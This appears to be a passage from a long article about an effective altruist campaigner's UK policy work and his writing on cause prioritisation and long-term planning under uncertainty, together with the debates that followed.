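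Hilton had described his interview as an hour of being asked whether all policy work was a waste of time. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, called this a strawman and said he asked AI alignment researchers similar questions. Hilton added a note to the post. On vetoes, one manager replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but conceded that a negative opinion on a policy project usually meant no grant.

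About a month later, Hilton wrote that he and Bergal had talked past each other. He said he had never run short of sensible things to ask for on AI, and pointed to a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk. He agreed that UK policy work had very little chance of reducing existential risk from AI, but the fund's managers kept returning to AI, and his post had been about policy in general. He estimated that AI risks were about three times as likely as pandemics and unknown risks, but that UK policy could address those other risks about six times as easily, which would make work on them about twice as valuable. These figures were guesses, and he made them before AI safety had become a major subject in British politics.

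### Advice, closure and return

In 2021 Hilton's main advice to other campaigners was to choose "doors that will open if pushed". He thought too many charities spend their time on policies that are impossible in the current climate when they could win smaller steps in the same direction. He added that there is no benefit in pushing for something that will happen anyway. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice at once, as the promise on risk assessment showed, because the more easily officials accept a change, the more likely it is that they were about to make it themselves. The best targets are probably changes that officials would accept but would never get round to making on their own.

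By December 2025 he had moved towards specific requests. He thought work on particular risks to future generations might have achieved more than trying to improve government in general, where change can be very slow. This brought him closer to what Larks and Myers had recommended. He also stressed the need to follow up, because a government can make a commitment and then do little about it. He had expected the group's gains to have faded, and was relieved that other organisations had carried on the work. He criticised effective altruist organisations that count meetings and press mentions as impact, and wanted policy groups to check their results after five and ten years.

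His other lesson was that small organisations are fragile. Brian resigned in March 2022 and Baylon took over most of the work, going full-time towards the end of the year. The group turned to her interests in defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton counts the creation of a strategic foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament among its successes, but he admits that effective altruist donors may for a while have funded work that didn't match their interests, and that he should have warned them more clearly.

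In early 2024 Baylon had a family emergency and went to the United States. The group had no steady funding to hire someone to cover for her, and without a secretariat it lost its registration that March. She began rebuilding it in mid-2025. Hilton says it registered again with new officers and resumed events in November 2025, then held a joint event with the Ukrainian group in December.

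## Choosing priorities when probabilities are unknown

In the summer of 2020, while running the parliamentary group, Hilton reviewed his career and looked for research on which problems he should work on next, but found very little. That August he published *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, complaining that effective altruists had made almost no progress on a question they claimed as their own. Cause prioritisation research compares whole problems, such as poverty and pandemics, to decide which deserve effort. Hilton thought cause prioritisation was the most valuable idea the movement had produced.

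### The missing research

When he ran the London group, Hilton told newcomers that the community was young and didn't have all the answers yet, but "after a few years the excuse got thin". He had little to offer people whose moral views were far from utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce. When he moved into policy, he found that most of the research was about where to give money, which was not much help to someone whose main resource was access to politicians.

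He described a movement split between "empiricals", who want hard data, ideally from randomised trials, and "theorists", who will choose a cause based on an expected value calculation, however uncertain its inputs. He admitted this was a caricature, and his own sympathies lay somewhere in between. He believed he could save a life for about £3,000 by donating to a proven charity, and he wanted better evidence before giving that up for something speculative.

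Hilton listed five kinds of research he wanted and marked the movement out of ten on each:

| Research | Score | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating many possible causes and comparing them | 5 | Funders studied individual causes but rarely compared them |
| Priorities for people with different moral views | 0 | No systematic work |
| Priorities for people with political power or media influence | 2 | A little past work by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity |
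| Evidence on growth, policy change and long-run effects, beyond what trials can test | 1 | GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had planned to expand into this but hadn't managed it |
| Evidence that people can influence the far future, and comparisons of ways to do so | 6 | Some work by the funder Open Philanthropy, and philosophy papers from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) |

That makes 14 out of 50, or 28%. The marks are Hilton's own impressions, based on published plans rather than interviews with the organisations. 80,000 Hours replied that it still aimed to spend about a tenth of its staff time on this sort of research, and Hilton corrected the post.

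He thought the main obstacle was that a new research organisation would struggle to show that its work changed anything. A big funder can act on its own research by moving its money, and 80,000 Hours already has an audience to advise. A newcomer has to do the research and also find somebody willing to use it. The lack of this research was easy to miss because several existing organisations had begun by comparing causes, then reached a conclusion and specialised. The work is also hard to staff because it draws on ethics, economics, history and international relations. Finally, funders tend to choose a cause and stick to it. Rethink Priorities had started with a strong interest in practical prioritisation, but followed the available funding and mostly studied animal welfare.

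Philip Trammell, a researcher at GPI, agreed that there should be more prioritisation research but thought Hilton might be looking for the wrong thing. He said that people who try to list the causes, work out the consequences of each and rank them usually find that this isn't the best way to choose. He compared it to a government weighing this year's GDP against this year's carbon emissions. Cutting emissions means less consumption now and less climate damage later, but also less capital for coping with the damage, and perhaps more temptation for people to emit next year. These effects interact, so nobody can finish listing them. Economists instead build a simplified model of the whole system and solve for the policy that best meets the government's objective. Trammell wanted effective altruists to model their own options this way, and cited his paper on whether philanthropists should give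 now or later as an example.

Building such a model helps with effects that interact, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that the conclusions of GPI's papers often depended on one or two unknown quantities, such as how often later events wipe out what an earlier effort achieved. Trammell agreed that empirical work would improve the models, but he didn't expect GPI's new economists to do it soon.

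Several people thought the research was scarce because it had become much harder. People comparing health charities can draw on a large published literature, but those comparing longtermist causes soon have to settle how fast AI will develop or what makes a future good. One commenter gave the example of AI Impacts, a research group that began essentially as a cause prioritisation project but found so little to build on that it turned to forecasting the speed of AI progress. Hilton answered that AI strategy was also difficult but was advancing much faster, and that the organisations had given other reasons for doing less, such as funding. He still thought underinvestment was the main cause, but allowed that he might be wrong.

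A later estimate, from 2025, supports his view that such work is rare. It covered ten organisations with the equivalent of about 222 people working full-time on prioritisation. About 89% of that work ranked projects within a single cause, 9% compared causes, and 2% compared particular projects across causes. GPI alone did four fifths of the work comparing causes. The split depends on how broadly one defines a cause, since comparing farmed and wild animals counts as work within one cause if that cause is "animal welfare", and the estimate doesn't show what the right share would be. But it counted all of 80,000 Hours' research as work within one cause because the charity had decided to concentrate on AI, which is the kind of specialisation Hilton had described.

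The most sceptical reply came from a self-described "jaded PhD student", who thought it would be a waste to pay researchers to find evidence about influencing the next few centuries, because nobody has been collecting data for long enough. Hilton said his experience of policy work had made him more hopeful. He reckoned that about two thirds of policy problems are easy, because somebody has already found an answer and the government only has to copy it. He suspected that some of the problem of deciding under uncertainty was easy in the same way, and that effective altruists had never looked at what other professions did.

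### Methods from defence, industry and government

Hilton looked for those answers himself. *How to think about an uncertain future*, by weeatquince in September 2020, described two groups that had moved away from basing decisions on predicted probabilities. One had formed around the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that began working with the US military on planning under uncertainty in the late 1980s. Its members came to doubt that more computing power would let them predict the future, and they developed ways of planning without a prediction. In assumption-based planning, for example, an organisation writes down its plan, identifies the assumptions essential to it, and asks what would happen if each turned out to be false.

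The other group was risk managers in industry. Hilton said a 1992 report on nuclear power stations recommended putting less weight on the likelihood estimate when a risk was very unlikely but very damaging, and warned against relying too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. After the 2008 financial crisis, new rules made senior bankers answerable for failures in the areas they managed, and he said the best firms largely stopped ranking risks by likelihood.

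They instead used vulnerability assessments, which study where a system could fail, whatever the cause, and don't depend on the likelihood of each threat. For example, a bank might find that all its payments run through one data centre. A flood, a fire or a cyber attack could each put the centre out of action, and the bank can arrange a backup without deciding which is most probable. Managers therefore avoid long arguments over estimates that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. But a bank with a hundred weaknesses and money to fix ten still needs some idea of which are likely to matter.

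weeatquince took no position on whether maximising expected value was the right ideal, and he still thought the calculations useful, especially for comparisons between different fields.

Thirteen months later he published a longer and friendlier version, *A practical guide to long-term planning*, based on two years of advising officials. He found that most good long-term plans become more detailed closer to the present. They start with a broad vision, then set targets 10 to 30 years away, more specific ones for the next few years, and finally a plan of action. UK climate policy follows this pattern. The law sets a target of net zero emissions by 2050, an independent committee recommends limits on emissions 5 to 15 years ahead, and ministers choose policies to stay within them.

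Hardly any organisation seems to set targets more than about 30 years ahead, even in forestry. Hilton took this as evidence that the best anyone can usually do is to be in a good position in 30 years. Critics told him that longtermists think in thousands or millions of years. He replied that a billion-year plan would be practically the same as a thousand-year one, and that people can only act within the period they can reasonably influence, which he put at tens to hundreds of years.

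Adaptive plans can cover longer periods because planners expect to change them. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers flood risk until the end of the century. Planners keep several options open, monitor how the risk is changing, and decide in advance what would make them change course. They don't need to know now how far the sea will rise, as long as they notice in time and can still build the defences they need. This approach would be much less useful against a disaster that arrives without warning.

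*A practical guide to long-term planning* still makes some use of numbers. Hilton suggested that philanthropists who want to leave money to future generations could use a discount rate to estimate how long a fund might last. At a rate of 0.7%, he got about 300 years. If that rate is the yearly chance of losing the fund, the fund has roughly a 12% chance of lasting 300 years.

### Robust satisficing

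When forecasts are poor, Hilton recommends robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across many scenarios instead of the one with the highest expected value. He compares it to building a bridge to withstand many times the force that engineers expect, in case they are overconfident.

Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes. Option A saves 1,000 lives in one scenario and none in any other. Option B saves 60 lives in every scenario. If the probability of A's scenario is *p*, A's expected value is 1,000*p* lives, which is more than B's 60 only if *p* is above 6%. If expert estimates of *p* run from 1% to 20%, A's expected value runs from 10 lives to 200, so the better choice depends on which expert the government believes. A planner who insists on saving at least 50 lives in every scenario chooses B and doesn't need to estimate *p*.

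But somebody has to choose the floor of 50, and if it were 70, neither option would pass. The rule also ignores how much the government might be giving up. If *p* is really 20%, choosing B means an average of 140 more deaths than choosing A, while if *p* is 1%, choosing A means only 50 more than choosing B. A planner who wanted to minimise the largest possible loss would therefore choose A. Hilton mentions roughly this idea, minimising regret, as another aim of planners who work under deep uncertainty. So two methods that avoid settling on a probability can lead to opposite choices.

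Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who was writing a paper on these methods with David Thorstad, told weeatquince in a comment that he found the field's ideas interesting but worried that they "smuggle probabilities in via the backdoor". Under certain assumptions, one well-known measure of robustness gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with every possibility treated as equally likely. In the illustration, someone who gave equal weight to every estimate between 1% and 20% would get an average of 10.5%, value A at 105 lives, and choose A. Mogensen also asked why a planner who cares about robustness should settle for "well enough" when they might be able to look for the most robust option.

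A simple floor avoids the hidden weighting but lets the worst scenario on the list decide everything. Another commenter illustrated where this could lead with a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet. Expected value reasoning seems to favour paying, however unlikely the threat, because any chance of infinite harm outweighs the loss of a wallet. Hilton had dismissed the puzzle as a problem only for people with no other way of making decisions. But if you can't rule out that the stranger is telling the truth, paying is also the plan that holds up in every scenario. Planners avoid this by leaving absurd scenarios off the list, but to do that they have to judge what is likely.

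### Objections from longtermists

The first reply to Hilton's post came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who said it described the problems of a "straw longtermist". Shah agreed that explicit expected value calculations were a poor way to reason, but doubted that real longtermists relied on them much. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, for instance, had argued against doing so. Hilton rewrote parts of the post and admitted that he had relied on "vague experience" rather than a proper assessment of how people made decisions. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, found examples on both sides. 80,000 Hours ranked causes with what amounted to an expected value estimate, but cautioned readers against explicitly trying to maximise expected value. Longtermists probably use these calculations a good deal, but more often to inform their judgement than to replace it.

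Shah also defended a kind of research that Hilton considered too speculative to be useful. Open Philanthropy had published a study of whether economic growth might become explosive this century. Shah said that if it had found this very unlikely, transformative AI would have looked unlikely too, and the funder might have moved money to other areas such as biosecurity. The study was worth doing because it could have changed the decision, even though it didn't. This is a strong reply, because a forecast too rough to rank two similar projects may still be good enough to rule something out.

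Hilton had little evidence for his own methods. When a commenter asked in August 2021 how he knew the US military was good at managing risk, he replied that he had "zero empirical historical evidence" that these planning tools had worked for it. He thought the theoretical case was strong, had been impressed by people he knew in British counter-terrorism, and believed that large institutions' habits deserved some initial trust. He called this "pretty weak evidence". Trust in institutions is also an awkward argument for someone who had spent two years documenting faults in the government's own risk assessment, though he was trying to pick out the best examples.

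He had underrated forecasting as well. Stephen Clare of Founders Pledge reminded him that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasters had beaten American intelligence analysts in forecasting contests. Nuño Sempere suggested that professionals might avoid forecasts because nobody can accuse them of being wrong if they never give a number. Two months later Sempere viewed Hilton's post more favourably, having found that an expected value calculation for one charity was "just really noisy". By 2021 Hilton was listing forecasting among the tools he recommended, and he conceded that practitioners might use it too little.

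St Jules also pointed out that malaria nets have long-run effects on population, economic growth and animals, and that nobody knows whether these are good or bad overall. This counts against Hilton's preference for proven charities. Philosophers call the problem cluelessness. Hilton thinks it is the same as deep uncertainty, and that planners' tools can manage it for practical purposes. These tools can help people choose a sensible course for the next few decades, but donors can't use them to work out whether the nets will have done more good than harm in 500 years. Donors who care equally about all future people therefore still have the original problem.

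Toby Ord, Hilton's co-author on the evidence to Parliament, raised the most important objection in October 2021, in the comments on *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021). He argued that longtermists mainly use their concern for the future to choose a cause. They choose existential risk because they believe it matters far more than a typical policy area, and he thought much of the benefit comes from that choice. Hilton was describing how to pursue long-term goals in an area somebody had already chosen. A longtermist might choose nuclear disarmament and then work on restoring a lapsed treaty, which is a short-term goal and may not need a long-term plan.

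Hilton mostly agreed, but he thought planning tools became useful earlier than Ord thought. He set out a sequence from ethics and worldview, through causes and interventions, to charities and detailed plans. He thought philosophy was best at the beginning, but wanted people to be using planning methods by the time they chose causes. He regularly had to decide whether to talk to politicians about AI, pandemics or better institutions. He said scenarios, vulnerability assessments and estimates of risk over short periods would have helped him make that decision more than most longtermist research.

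Jack Malde, who had commented on a draft, asked whether the tools would radically change which existential risks seemed most pressing. Hilton doubted it, though he expected somewhat more attention to building a world that could withstand unforeseen dangers, "not just AI and bio". This is a large concession on the choice of causes, because it means that people using the calculations he distrusted had chosen roughly the right risks. His case is stronger on how to address those risks, since people who agree that pandemics matter can still disagree about whether to prepare for influenza or for any infectious disease.

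Malde wanted to see the methods applied to a real longtermist problem. He asked what a 30-year vision for preventing misaligned AI would look like, and what was wrong with simply doing the technical research and persuading important people to take it seriously. Hilton agreed that the methods needed testing, and said they added little where the solution was technical and fairly obvious, such as research into how AI systems work internally. He said they would be more useful for making sure that whoever eventually develops very powerful AI has good incentives, though he didn't work through a plan for that.

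### Research at AIM

Hilton had hoped to do this kind of research for longtermists. In a footnote to *A practical guide to long-term planning*, he wrote that he had spent months looking for somewhere to compare longtermist policies and had come to feel that nobody wanted the work. Charity Entrepreneurship (now AIM), a mostly neartermist organisation whose research has included policy and health security, hired him to compare policies instead. He was still doing little of the research he had found missing in 2020. By the 2025 estimate, AIM had about four full-time researchers ranking projects within causes and at most a fifth of one post for comparing causes.

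The job meant making decisions on imperfect evidence, where a single uncertain number can change which project looks better. In 2026 AIM reviewed 15 pieces of evidence on how to weigh intense pain against milder pain, and cut the ratio it used from 1,000 to 50. If one project prevents an hour of intense pain and another prevents 100 hours of milder pain, the first does ten times as much good as the second under the old ratio, but half as much under the new one.
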